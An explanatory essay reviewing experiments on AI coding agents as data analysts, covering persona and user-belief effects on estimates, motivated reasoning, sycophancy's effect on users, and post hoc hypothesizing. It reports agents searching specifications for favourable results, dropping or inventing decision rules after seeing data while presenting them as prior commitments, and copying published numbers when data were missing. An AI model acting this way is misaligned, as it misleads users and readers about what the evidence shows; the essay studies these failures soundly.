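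Models also differ in whether they search for a favorable result. Gunsilius and colleagues asked for the most statistically compelling result from the data of a well-known study of minimum wages and employment. GPT-6.1 Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the numbers looked favorable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 used the same specification every time. An agent's description of its own work doesn't reliably show whether it searched. In a third test, a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank asked Luna to lead a policy brief with the most compelling finding in the immigration data. Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search but was still 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis when the result was significant.

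## How a user's stated belief changes the analysis

Suppose the director of the mathematics course writes, "I'm convinced this course works. Please analyze the data rigorously." The director states a belief but doesn't ask for a particular result. An agent could ignore the belief or look harder for problems when a result contradicts it. Experiments have found different effects of a stated belief, even when they used the same survey data on immigration.

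### Ten rounds with opposing beliefs

Miao and colleagues gave Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, four questions on which human researchers have disagreed:

- whether immigration affects public support for social programs
- whether coffee affects health
- whether social media affects teenagers' mental health
- whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index

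Each question had two opposing personas, and each agent had one of them in its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. On immigration and coffee, the personas disagreed about the direction of the effect, while on the other two questions one persona believed in an effect and the other doubted it. The anti-immigration persona wanted much tougher laws and thought the evidence generally showed that immigration undermines support for welfare, and the pro-immigration persona held the opposite views. Both prompts ended with the same instruction to analyze the data rigorously, and neither called for a particular finding.

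Each run then followed the same steps:

1. In the first round, the agent fitted ten specifications and recorded the results.
2. In each of the next nine rounds, it reviewed its earlier results, explained what it would change and fitted ten more. The instructions told it to vary the outcome, the predictor, the statistical method, the sample, the time period, the construction of variables and the controls.
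3. After the tenth round, it chose one of the 100 specifications as its main finding.

Miao and colleagues ran each persona 20 times, for 160 runs in total. The results below cover the 137 runs whose reports passed an AI review for major errors.

On immigration, each estimate is the change in the probability of supporting a social program when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The pro-immigration agents' average estimate was 0.020, or two percentage points, higher than the anti-immigration agents' average. This gap is about twelve times the size of the median estimate, −0.0017, across all the specifications that Miao and colleagues later pooled. Opposing personas also produced different results on the other three questions.

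Miao and colleagues tested whether the gap depended on a real effect by reshuffling the immigration figures among roughly 107 combinations of country and survey year. This broke any real link between immigration and attitudes, but the opposing personas still differed by 0.008 (p = 0.000001), so analytic choices alone can produce a gap. This gap is 40% of the size of the one in the real data, but analytic choices may account for more than 40% of the real gap. Real countries differ in ways that push some specifications toward negative estimates and others toward positive ones, which probably gave the agents a wider range of results to choose from.

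### The comparison with human teams

Miao and colleagues compared the agents with 42 of the human teams that had analyzed the same survey. The gap between the two sides was 0.028 among these teams, so the agents reproduced about 72% of it.

The 72% figure depends on a questionable comparison with human teams. Miao and colleagues labeled teams anti-immigration if they strongly believed the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social programs, and pro-immigration if their belief was weak. Borjas and Breznau had instead used the teams' policy views. A person can favor open borders and still expect immigration to weaken support for welfare. Auspurg and Brüderl also dispute the link between the teams' views and their results. If the gap between the human teams is partly noise, the percentage isn't meaningful. The difference between the two groups of agents doesn't depend on this comparison,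 because Miao and colleagues assigned the agents' beliefs.

The gap in Z statistics between anti- and pro-immigration agents was −5.7, compared with −0.6 among the human teams. A Z statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and a result is significant at the 0.05 level when Z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The agents' gap is wide enough for the two sides to report significant results in opposite directions, which requires Z statistics more than 3.92 apart.

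The two comparisons differ because the agents' estimates were precise. The 95% confidence intervals in their specifications were 0.014 wide on average, a standard error of about 0.0036. A gap of 0.020 is between five and six times that. Someone reading two agents' reports would see apparently strong evidence on both sides. The human teams had a larger gap in estimates but a small one in Z, which suggests that some large but imprecise estimates account for much of the gap in estimates.

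### Exploration and selection

Since the agents recorded every specification, Miao and colleagues could see when the gap appeared. Write *G*₁ for the difference between the two personas' average estimates in round one, *G*₁₀ for the difference in round ten, and *G*_F for the difference between the estimates they finally chose. Then

*G*_F = *G*₁ + (*G*₁₀ − *G*₁) + (*G*_F − *G*₁₀)

The first bracket is exploration, the change from fitting different specifications over the rounds. The second is selection, the change from choosing one result to report. On all four questions, *G*₁ was close to zero, the gap grew over the ten rounds, and choosing the result to report widened it further.

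The gap between personas was near zero in the first ten specifications and grew after the agents saw results, which is how Gelman and Loken's forking paths work. If the personas had simply led agents to prefer different methods, the first ten specifications should already have differed. How much of the gap comes from exploration and how much from selection depends partly on how the two are defined. An agent could choose its final result from any round, and the earlier rounds had smaller gaps. Comparing the final choices with the average of all 100 specifications, instead of with round ten, would attribute more of the gap to selection and less to exploration.

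Two agents' notes show how similar results can lead to different analyses. Both agents had fitted simple regressions that pooled all the countries and had found small negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent described them as "consistently negative" and listed examples. The pro-immigration agent wrote that the approach "likely suffers from cross-country confounds", meaning that countries with more immigrants may differ in other ways that affect attitudes. It decided to add country and year fixed effects, which compare each country with itself over time.

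The pro-immigration agent's objection was a good one that many social scientists would have raised, but the agent showed bias by raising it only after an unwelcome estimate. The agent also didn't need to know which correction would help its case, because an agent that keeps revising after disappointing results will eventually find more favorable ones. This particular correction, adding country fixed effects, tended to work against the pro-immigration side, since it made a positive estimate somewhat less likely across the pooled specifications.

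Over the ten rounds, each side came to favor the choices that suited its position. After adjustment for other choices, specifications that used immigrants' share of the population had about one-ninth the odds of a positive estimate, while those that used the flow of migrants had about five times the odds. Pro-immigration agents' odds of using the flow were 2.2 times those of anti-immigration agents, and their odds of using the share were 0.62 times as high. The two sides' specifications still overlapped considerably.

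The personas' results still differed when Miao and colleagues specified the measure of immigration. In that rerun, they told every agent to estimate the effect of immigrants' population share on a combined score for all six social programs. The results also differed when OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, replaced Claude Code.

### The same survey, with the plan written first

Alizadeh and colleagues also used the immigration data to test the effect of a stated belief. They repeated their 20 runs each of Claude Code and Codex, but added one sentence to the start of the prompt. It told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and therefore supported tougher laws.

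The average estimate hardly changed, going from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents, slightly away from the stated belief. The number of runs that concluded in favor of the hypothesis rose from two to five out of 20 for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex. Differences of this size often arise by chance. But with so few runs, a real rise from 10% to 25% would usually go undetected, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect on verdicts.

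Alizadeh and colleagues concluded that the user's stated belief changed the agents' methods but not their results. Claude Code used simpler models and included more countries; Italy, Austria and Portugal each appeared about 35 to 38 percentage points more often. Codex kept roughly the same countries but used more complex models, for example adding country and year fixed effects 28 percentage points more often. The changes in the two agents' choices were essentially uncorrelated.

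This evidence for a change in methods is weak because none of the individual shifts was statistically detectable. Among 193 recorded decisions, some will differ widely between any two batches of 20 runs, even if both use the same prompt. The lack of correlation between the two agents would be expected if the shifts were random, although it could also mean that the agents respond differently to a belief.

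Alizadeh and colleagues also found no clear sign that the belief pushed either agent toward the choices that anti-immigration researchers had made. They examined only eight choices that Borjas and Breznau had linked to researchers' views, so they could rule out a close match to the human pattern but not a loose one.

The modest effect of plain belief in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* points in the same direction.

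### Beliefs that come from the model

A model can also bring its own beliefs to an analysis. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, tested this without assigning the models a persona. Yang first asked four models to compare pairs of claims and say which was more likely. All four judged alcohol a more plausible cause of cancer of the pharynx than COVID-19 vaccination. Each model then analyzed 20,000 artificial health records. The numbers were the same every time, but the exposure was labeled alcohol, vaccination or just "exposure X".

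Yang had built a harmful effect into the data. An analyst who controlled for characteristics people had before the exposure would find that the exposure multiplied the odds of cancer by about 1.8 to 1.9. The data also included follow-up visits and medication use, which came after the exposure, and controlling for these makes the effect look smaller. In the mathematics course, controlling for how much people practiced during the ten weeks would do something similar, because extra practice may be one of the ways the course raises scores.

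GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, concluded that alcohol was harmful in every alcohol run, but that the vaccine was harmful in only 12% of vaccine runs. Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash also tended to find harm from alcohol but not from the vaccine. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached the same conclusions under both labels. The choice of controls partly explains these results. Opus preferred a specification that included the later variables in 6% of the alcohol runs and 66% of the vaccine runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never preferred one under either label.

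A different conclusion isn't necessarily a mistake. Bayesian reasoning combines new evidence with prior beliefs, so an analyst might reasonably demand stronger evidence against a vaccine than against alcohol. The analyst might also think the two exposures call for different controls, but shouldn't choose those controls based on which way they move the answer.

To test this, Yang built a second dataset in which the exposure was harmless and controlling for the later variables made it look harmful. GLM-5.2 now preferred the flawed specification in 20% of the alcohol runs and Gemini in 12%, while neither preferred it in any vaccine run. These two models' choices followed the result they expected rather than a fixed view about controls. The evidence for Opus is mixed because it always chose the correct controls in the second dataset. Yang calls the evidence for motivated reasoning suggestive.

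Clearer instructions reduced the difference. In the original dataset, GLM-5.2 found harm 88 percentage points more often for alcohol than for the vaccine. The gap fell to 72 points when Yang specified that the estimand was the total effect of the exposure, and to 54 when Yang also stated that the two variables came after the exposure. Users who keep their opinions out of the prompt still have to name the subject of the study, and for some models that may be enough to affect the analysis.

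### Testing explanations for the disagreement

The four experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues | *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* | Yang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the belief | Persona, with a reminder every round | One sentence at the start | Persona | The model itself |
| Beliefs compared | Opposite | Anti-immigration and neutral | Opposite | Likely and unlikely claims |
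| When the agent chose specifications | Over ten rounds, seeing earlier results | In a plan written before any analysis | Freely, in one session | Freely, in one session |
| Result compared | The one chosen estimate | Average of all estimates, and verdicts | Verdict and main p-value | Preferred estimate and verdict |
| Models | Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, two Qwen3 models | Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GLM-5.2, GPT-5.6 Sol |
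| Effect of the belief | Large | None detected on results | Modest | Large for some models |

Alizadeh and colleagues averaged over every specification an agent ran, which would hide an agent's preference for one result over the others. The records from Miao and colleagues show how much this could matter, because they include both the averages and the figures agents finally chose. The averages had already moved apart by round ten, before any agent made its final choice. Averaging can therefore hide the selection channel but not the exploration channel, so it can't be the whole explanation.

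**Having to pick one result.** The same records show that a forced choice widens the gap, though a gap can appear without one. A forced choice doesn't guarantee a large gap either, since agents in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* also had to report a single main estimate, and opposite beliefs made only a modest difference. Those agents had a fixed estimand, but the rerun by Miao and colleagues suggests that fixing the estimand doesn't remove the effect of a belief.

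Miao and colleagues would have found almost nothing if they had stopped their experiment after round one. Alizadeh and colleagues' agents were in a similar position throughout. They had to write a plan before running any analysis and then follow it exactly, and they were told not to tune their results. Under the neutral prompt, Claude Code still fitted about 50 specifications per run, so fitting many specifications isn't enough to produce a gap. The gap seems to depend on whether the agent sees results before it decides what to try next. Yang's agents could see results first, and they showed large effects in a single session, without ten compulsory rounds.

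This is the best-supported explanation, but no experiment has isolated it. Miao and colleagues began every round by telling the agent to recall its perspective, so the effect of more rounds can't be separated from the effect of more reminders. Alizadeh and colleagues also told their agents that an earlier study had found no general effect, which may have counteracted the stated belief.

Miao and colleagues describe their prompts as stating only a belief, but the prompts also told the agent to approach empirical analysis from its perspective and to trust its own judgment about which findings were most credible. An agent could reasonably read this as permission to favor results that fit the belief. Alizadeh and colleagues stated a belief without explaining how to use it. The positive persona in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* told the agent to expect confirmation but also to follow sound practice.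 Nobody has compared these wordings within one experimental design, so we can't tell from the data how much they matter.

Giving an agent a belief also differs from telling it what the user believes. Miao and colleagues and Alizadeh and colleagues assigned beliefs to their agents, so the agents were playing a part. The course director's message tells the agent what the user believes, and its main risk is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user's views or wishes. The beliefs that Rewolinski and colleagues stated in their soccer prompts are closer to an ordinary user's remark, and they probably had little effect. The large gap that Miao and colleagues found is therefore stronger evidence about agents with an assigned viewpoint than about agents whose user mentions an opinion.

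Yang found that models can respond very differently to the same task, so the choice of model could explain some of the disagreement. Newer models didn't consistently resist beliefs better. The oldest models in the table showed only modest effects, while Opus 4.8, which is newer than the Opus 4.7 that Alizadeh and colleagues used, showed large ones. The effect also appears in more than one company's models, since both Claude Code and Codex produced a gap under Miao and colleagues' procedure.

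Alizadeh and colleagues compared an anti-immigration prompt with a neutral one. If opposite beliefs push results equally far in opposite directions, this comparison would show only half of the gap that Miao and colleagues measured. The two experiments' estimates are also in different units, so it is hard to tell whether Alizadeh and colleagues could have detected a shift of that size.

A direct test would use one model and one dataset and vary the reminders, the advance plan and the forced choice separately. A run in the experiment by Miao and colleagues cost about $1.68, so another 160 would cost less than $270.

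### What agreement does to the user

An analysis that is biased toward the user's belief can also make the user more certain of it. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, showed that this can happen even to someone who reasons perfectly, if they don't know how the chatbot chose its evidence.

Their argument begins with a user who has seen some initial data, *d*₀, and gives each hypothesis *h* a probability *p*(*h* | *d*₀). The user picks a guess, *h**, with those probabilities and tells it to a chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would ignore the guess and return a new example from the real world. A sycophantic one returns an example, *d*₁, of the kind that would be typical if the guess were true. The user updates by Bayes' rule as if the example were ordinary evidence:

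*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) = *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) *p*(*h* | *d*₀) / Σ *p*(*d*₁ | *h*′) *p*(*h*′ | *d*₀)

The denominator sums over all the hypotheses and gives the probability that the user would assign to seeing this example. The chatbot bases its examples on guesses drawn from the user's own beliefs, so the example appears with that same probability. The two probabilities cancel when averaged over guesses and examples, leaving the original belief, *p*(*h* | *d*₀), so across many users the conversations bring beliefs no closer to the truth.

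Suppose hypotheses A and B are equally plausible, and A is true. A certain kind of example turns up 80% of the time under A and 20% under B. With an unbiased chatbot, users' average belief in A rises from 50% to 68% after one example. With a sycophantic one, it rises to 68% among those who guessed A and falls to 32% among those who guessed B. The overall average stays at 50%, but both groups become more confident in their guesses.

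Batista and Griffiths then recruited 557 people for a game in which they had to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. Everyone first saw 2-4-6. They guessed the rule, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, received another set from a chatbot running GPT-5.1, and repeated this until they had made three guesses. The true rule was that all three numbers were even. Many narrower rules also fit the first set, such as "each number is two more than the last".

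The researchers varied the chatbot's instructions across five conditions. When told to confirm the participant's guess, it might offer 8-10-12, and when told to challenge the guess, it might offer 2-8-14. In the third condition, it took sets of even numbers from a random list. In the fourth, it flattered the participant but had no instructions about which numbers to show. The fifth was the default, in which it simply ran the game.

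| Chatbot's behavior | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random sets | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Sets that challenged the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Sets that confirmed the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People using the default chatbot were about as bad at finding the rule as those whose chatbot deliberately confirmed their guesses, and they also became more confident. Flattery doesn't seem to be what kept people from finding the rule, because 11.8% of those in the flattery condition found it.

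The evidence on confidence is stronger than the evidence on discovery. The difference in discovery between the confirming and challenging sets could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). The much larger difference between the default and random sets was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but it came from an exploratory comparison. In the random condition, 16% of people left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the confirming condition. These departures probably don't explain the result, since about a quarter of the random group would still have found the rule even if everyone who left had failed.

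An AI analyst working from fixed data can still choose which of 720 results to show its user. If the course director's belief influences that choice, the director will see a supportive estimate and may mistake it for independent evidence. A skeptical colleague who states the opposite belief could get a different estimate from the same 200 people's data and also become more certain. Unlike the players, researchers can ask for the other specifications or run them, but they have less reason to do so when the first estimate seems to confirm what they believe.

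## How the written conclusion can depart from the estimates

An AI analyst usually ends with a set of estimates and a written conclusion about whether they support the hypothesis. To reach that conclusion, it needs a decision rule for which patterns of results count as support. Two analysts with identical estimates can reach opposite conclusions if their rules differ. A user's instructions can also change the conclusion while barely affecting the estimates.

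### Six estimates and four rules

Suppose another city offers the mathematics course to 200 adults by lottery and scores six topics separately, each out of 100. Each estimate has a standard error of 1.7 points.

| Topic | Estimated gain (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 3.7 | 0.03 |
| Percentages | 3.5 | 0.04 |
| Algebra | 2.4 | 0.16 |
| Geometry | 1.9 | 0.26 |
| Graphs | 0.9 | 0.60 |
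| Probability | −0.6 | 0.72 |

The rule determines whether these results count as support for the hypothesis that the course raises scores. The last column below shows how often each rule would lead to a conclusion of support if the course had no effect and every pair of estimates had a correlation of 0.5.

| Rule for declaring support | What the data show | Verdict | False support |
|---|---|---|---|
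| At least four of the six gains are significant | Two are | Not supported | 0.4% |
| The average gain is significant | 2.0 points, p = 0.13 | Not supported | 2.5% |
| At least one gain is significant | Two are | Supported | 10% |
| At least five of the six estimates are positive | Five are | Supported | 29% |

The first rule is so strict that it would often miss a real but modest effect. The last rule is less demanding than it sounds. It would give false support only 11% of the time if the six estimates were independent, but estimates from the same people tend to fall on the same side of zero, so the rate is higher. An analyst who chooses the rule after seeing the estimates can report either verdict without changing a number or running another regression.

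Alizadeh and colleagues call the choices that produce estimates the design layer and the step from estimates to a conclusion the verdict layer. They argue that variety in the design layer is useful because it shows how far results depend on the method, but that the verdict layer needs discipline, since otherwise the many specifications let an analyst choose the conclusion. Human analysts don't always apply a consistent rule either. In the original immigration study, the share of a team's results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in teams' conclusions.

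### Same estimates, opposite verdicts

Alizadeh and colleagues ran Claude Code and Codex another 20 times each on the immigration data to see whether a prompt could affect the estimates and the written conclusion separately. This time, the prompt asked the agent to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and select the results that best matched the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policies. The researchers then read each run's conclusion and coded its verdict by hand.

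| | Claude Code, neutral | Claude Code, confirmatory | Codex, neutral | Codex, confirmatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs concluding that the data support the hypothesis | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Estimates significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Estimates not significant | 77.5% | 69.7% | 60.8% | 70.3% |
| Estimates significantly positive | 3.8% | 4.3% | 15.8% | 5.0% |

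Claude Code's verdicts almost completely reversed, while its share of significant negative estimates rose by about seven percentage points. (Another passage in the paper gives the share under the neutral prompt as 19.3%.) The confidence intervals for the two shares overlap, but with only 20 runs per prompt, this doesn't rule out a real increase. Among other changes to its methods, Claude Code used clustered standard errors, which account for similar answers within a group such as a country, in 19.5% of specifications, down from 35.9%. Leaving them out often makes estimates look more precise than they are, which may explain part of the rise in significant estimates.

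Even so, the estimates can't explain the new verdicts. At a rate of 26%, a set of six estimates would contain between one and two significant negative ones on average, compared with about one at the old rate. Both averages are well below the four out of six that some of Claude Code's own plans had required.

For Codex, the change from three supporting verdicts to five could easily be chance. Its significant positive estimates fell from 15.8% to 5.0%. A positive estimate contradicts the hypothesis, so an agent looking for support would be expected to produce fewer of them. It is therefore unclear why Alizadeh and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the prompt did not steer Codex's choice of specifications. The drop may still be chance, since these intervals overlap too.

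### What happened to the decision rules

Alizadeh and colleagues compared the rule in each agent's advance plan with the verdict in its conclusion. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans (12 in one passage of the paper) contained an explicit rule, such as declaring support if at least four of six estimates were negative and significant. Under the confirmatory prompt, eight did. Rules requiring a minimum number of supportive results appeared in six runs under the neutral prompt and two under the confirmatory one.

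Omitted rules can explain only part of the reversal. The paper attributes it to them because at least 10 of the 12 confirmatory runs without a rule concluded in favor of the hypothesis, compared with two of nine such runs under the neutral prompt. But at least six of the eight confirmatory runs with a rule must also have declared support, since 18 confirmatory runs did so and only 12 had no rule. Under the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule declared support. If the only change had been three more plans without a rule, Claude Code would have produced about three supporting verdicts instead of 18.

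A larger change came at the writing stage, where ten of the neutral conclusions quoted a rule from the plan but only two of the confirmatory ones did. So most of the confirmatory runs that had written a rule reached a verdict without citing it.

Only three runs openly loosened their criterion, and they did so in different ways:

- Run 6 introduced a new rule after seeing the results. It noted that 16 of 18 main estimates pointed in the predicted direction and decided that "the most defensible single-word characterization is support".
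- Run 10 had planned to rely on a test of all the outcomes combined, which was not significant. It admitted that the conclusion depended on the choice of summary and chose a looser count instead.
- Run 4 relied on a result with a p-value of 0.10, which it described as "the largest negative point estimate".

Run 6's argument is weaker than it looks because its 18 estimates came from the same surveys and so were not independent. If there were no real effect and the estimates were independent, at least 16 would point in the predicted direction less than 0.1% of the time. If there were no real effect but every pair of estimates had a correlation of 0.5, this would happen about 16% of the time, though the actual correlations are unknown.

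Codex moved slightly the other way. Three of its confirmatory plans had an explicit section on the decision rule, while none of its neutral plans did. Five confirmatory runs, up from one neutral run, also used a rule that declares support if *either* the share of immigrants *or* the yearly change has a significant negative effect. Such a rule keeps the 0.05 threshold for each test but can nearly double the chance of false support.

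A stated belief may have had a milder effect of the same kind. *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, an earlier draft of the paper by Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, describes two runs from the experiment that gave Claude Code an anti-immigration view. In one, the agent required only a significant combined result and four outcomes with the same sign, then declared support at a p-value of exactly 0.050. In the other, it formally concluded that support was lacking, but pointed out that 16 of 20 estimates were negative, in line with the belief. The belief may not have been the cause, since there are only two examples and the agent's rules also varied between runs under the neutral prompt.

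### Whether Claude Code merely followed instructions

The user asked in the prompt for results that matched the hypothesis, so it is fair to object that Claude Code simply did as it was told. The experiment doesn't show that Claude Code favors the hypothesis without such a request, since it supported the hypothesis in only two neutral runs. Alizadeh and colleagues do not interpret the verdicts as deliberate manipulation. They suggest that the agent may have been following instructions or trying to write a coherent account of ambiguous evidence.

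But the request conflicted with the standard instructions to follow the plan and not to tune results. An agent could have selected the most supportive estimates, as asked, and still concluded that the overall evidence was weak. Codex received the same instructions and mostly continued to find a lack of support. The conflict is hard to assess fully because the paper doesn't print the whole confirmatory prompt. Its results section quotes the request to select supportive findings, while its methods section describes a more neutral request to audit an earlier study's null result.

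An AI that follows its instructions can also mislead a reader who never sees the prompt. If it was asked to select the results that best fit the hypothesis, it would mislead the reader by writing only that "the data support the hypothesis." Disclosing that it selected those results as requested would make the conclusion honest, though not very useful.

Alizadeh and colleagues do not report how many of the 18 supporting conclusions disclosed the selection, so we can't tell how many of these runs amount to p-hacking. The examples show partial disclosure at best. In run 10, the agent told readers that its verdict depended on the summary it chose. In run 6, the agent stated its rule but described it as one that "I commit to here", although it had introduced the rule after seeing the results. The agents also had to save a table of all their estimates, so someone who checked the files could have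 found the unsupportive ones.

The problem probably extends beyond this dataset. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, agents told to seek confirmation overstated their findings far more often than other agents did.

### Answers without an analysis

A conclusion can also have no estimate to support it. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* uses SocSci-Repro-Bench, a benchmark of 221 tasks drawn from 54 published papers. For ten of the tasks, the correct answer is that the data are missing.

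The confirmatory prompt here came from a principal investigator who wanted to report uncertainty "as accurately and transparently as possible". The investigator then asked the agent to try alternative approaches and select the results closest to those in the original paper. For this test, the agents also received the paper, which they did not have in the basic version of the benchmark. A separate test gave them the paper without the confirmatory prompt, so the effect of the prompt can be separated from the effect of having the paper.

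| | Code and data only | With the paper | With the paper and confirmatory prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, all tasks | 93.4% | 94.5% | 94.1% |
| Claude Code, missing-data tasks | 100% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Codex, all tasks | 62.1% | 65.4% | 74.1% |
| Codex, missing-data tasks | 100% | 90.0% | 60.0% |

On the missing-data tasks, access to the published numbers had already lowered Claude Code's accuracy from 100% to 63.3% before the prompt was added, so the prompt didn't cause the fall to 70% mentioned earlier. For Codex, most of the drop came after the prompt was added. Each figure covers ten tasks attempted three times, so with the prompt Codex gave nine fewer correct answers out of 30 than with access alone, and Claude Code gave two more.

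When the agents got these tasks wrong, they reported numbers from the paper in place of results they didn't have. This differs from searching through specifications for a match, because the agents had no data to analyze. A reader who saw only the answers might think they confirmed the original finding, when the agents had copied it.

The confirmatory prompt also helped Codex complete tasks. Codex failed to produce a result in 12.2% of tasks when given the paper alone, but in only 0.5% when also given the prompt. Having a target answer apparently made it keep working when its code broke.

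### What a check of the coefficients would miss

A common way to test an AI analyst for bias is to compare its estimates under different prompts. For Claude Code's immigration runs, this test would show little effect from the confirmatory prompt. A specification curve, which sorts the estimates from all the specifications, would look much the same under both prompts. But the written conclusions supported the hypothesis in 16 more runs out of 20 under the confirmatory prompt.

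Part of this contrast may arise because pooling every estimate hides which ones the agent relied on, and this could have happened in the stated-belief experiment. The bias can therefore come from which estimates the agent chose to rely on as well as from how it interpreted them, and a full table of coefficients shows neither.

Software can misread a run's written conclusion. In an appendix, Alizadeh and colleagues used text-matching software to record each run's conclusion, and it marked the hypothesis as supported for 61% of Claude Code's specifications under the neutral prompt. Only two runs had actually supported it, and no run fitted more than 107 of the 1,058 specifications, so the correct figure can't be above about 20%. The researchers warn that these codes are approximate, and they use hand-coded verdicts for their main results.

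A written conclusion can also depart from the estimates when nobody asks for a particular result. In *NIBench*, Zhong, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra data from a long-running study of Alzheimer's disease and asked them to judge 36 published claims as supported, contradicted or undetermined. Each model judged every claim three times. When the researchers reran the agents' code, it reproduced the reported numbers in all 18 runs and passed every check for data-processing errors. Yet each model agreed with the experts' reference answer in only 79 of 108 judgments, or 73%.

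Neither model labeled a claim "supported" when the reference answer was "contradicted", or the reverse. Their answers differed from the experts' on whether the evidence was strong enough for a definite answer. Opus was too certain in 18 judgments and too cautious in 11, while GPT-6 Astra was too certain in 7 and too cautious in 22.

One claim concerned people with two biological signs of Alzheimer's, abnormal levels of the proteins amyloid and tau. Both models found that six of 36 such people developed dementia, compared with two of more than 340 people with neither sign. The experts counted the claim as supported because it held in all 16 of their specifications and in 98% of 300 random resamples of the participants. Opus agreed in all three runs. GPT-6 Astra called the claim undetermined each time because so few people had developed dementia, even though its own 95% confidence interval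 excluded the value for no difference.

Opus made the opposite mistake on a claim about changes over time. The association appeared in only 68% of 2,000 resampled repetitions, so the experts classified the claim as undetermined, but Opus classified it as supported in all three runs. In one run, Opus's own resampling gave an interval that included zero, but it discounted this result because 94% of its alternative specifications were significant. Those specifications all used the same participants, so their agreement gave little indication of whether the association would appear in a different sample.

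## Hypotheses and results chosen after the fact in AI-written papers

In most of the experiments so far, researchers gave the agent a hypothesis to test. An agent that writes a whole paper may also choose the hypothesis. If it chooses after looking at the data, it can open the paper by presenting a result it already found as a prediction, which is called post hoc hypothesizing.

### How a discovery becomes a prediction

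Suppose the prompt for the mathematics-course data is "Write a paper about this course." The agent finds no clear effect overall, splits the sample, and sees that the 25 women over 40 who took the course scored 8 points higher than the 25 who waited (p = 0.02). It then drafts an introduction arguing that women of that generation should gain the most from a second chance, because many of them were steered away from mathematics at school. If young men had shown the gain instead, the agent could have written that people who left school recently find it easiest to return to study.

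An AI-written paper can mislead readers about when its hypothesis was chosen even if every sentence in it is true. The explanation can be plausible, the sample correctly described and the p-value correctly reported. Papers present the hypothesis before the result, whatever order the work followed, so readers can't tell from the text whether the result was predicted or the hypothesis was written to fit it.

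Language models are good at explaining results after the fact. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski describes giving Claude a dataset of pure noise, for which it wrote a justification of each spurious finding. An agent may present such an explanation as its original hypothesis without intending to mislead, because it has learned to write papers from published ones, which state the hypothesis first even when the authors thought of it after seeing the results.

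An agent's session log preserves the order of events. In *Claude Code 50* (2026), a post on the blog causalinf, the economist Scott Cunningham describes reading the logs of agents that had estimated the effect of minimum wages on employment. He had given them slightly different statements about what to expect. In the logs, Claude Code ran a model, looked at the estimate and wrote that it would try another model because the result was not what it expected. The post doesn't report how many logs contain such passages. According to Personal Learnings' *Scott's Mixtape*, a collection of summaries of Cunningham's posts, the experiment used 300 agents, and those primed to expect job losses changed the statistical model, the years covered and the measure of treatment. Their estimates became more negative, and they stated them more confidently. Cunningham doubts that journals could rely on submitted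 logs, since an author can easily cut them.

### Why a chosen hypothesis passes robustness checks

A skeptical reader of the paper on women over 40 might ask for robustness checks, which repeat the analysis with other controls, exclusions or models. These checks are useful when the analyst has found the one odd specification that gives a significant result, but much less useful when the analyst has searched through hypotheses.

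In *P-hacked Hypotheses Are Deceivingly Robust* (2016), a post on the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn argued that a hypothesis chosen by its result can still pass robustness checks. Searching through subgroups is one common way to choose a hypothesis like this. As an example, Simonsohn explored a large US survey until he found that people with odd-numbered respondent IDs were more likely to read horoscopes (p < 0.01). He added a mock theory that the "oddness" of the number nudges people toward unconventional sources of information. Adding more and more control variables barely changed the estimate.

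By chance, more horoscope readers in the sample had received odd numbers. The controls couldn't help because every reanalysis of the same people has the same imbalance.

A short calculation shows how little a passed check can mean. Let *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ be the Z statistics (estimates divided by their standard errors) of the original result and the robustness check, and let ρ be the correlation between them. If there is no real effect, then for a given *Z*₁ the check will average

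ρ × *Z*₁

with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). Take *Z*₁ = 2.5, which is a p-value of about 0.01, and ρ = 0.9, which is plausible for two analyses of nearly the same data. The check then averages 2.25 and exceeds 1.96 about 75% of the time, even though the hypothesis is false. If the effect were real, with a true size of 2.5 standard errors, the check would pass about 89% of the time. Passing is therefore only 1.2 times as likely for the real effect as for the false one.

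A new sample of the same size is far more informative than any number of reanalyses of the first. It would give a significant result in the predicted direction 71% of the time if the effect were real and 2.5% of the time if it were not, so that result is about 28 times as likely when the effect is real. For the claim about women over 40 in the mathematics course, the new sample could come from a second intake. Showing the results for every other subgroup would also help, because readers could then see how many hypotheses had been available.

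AI has also removed most of the time that robustness checks used to take. Nic Fishman and Gabriel Sekeres model an editor facing researchers who can keep testing at a fixed cost per test, stop when it suits them and disclose selectively. In *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*, dyb summarizes the pair's working paper and concludes that stricter thresholds are not enough when evidence becomes easy to generate. Researchers would have to commit in advance to the full set of hypotheses they might test, so that an editor could examine all of them and not only the one that survived.

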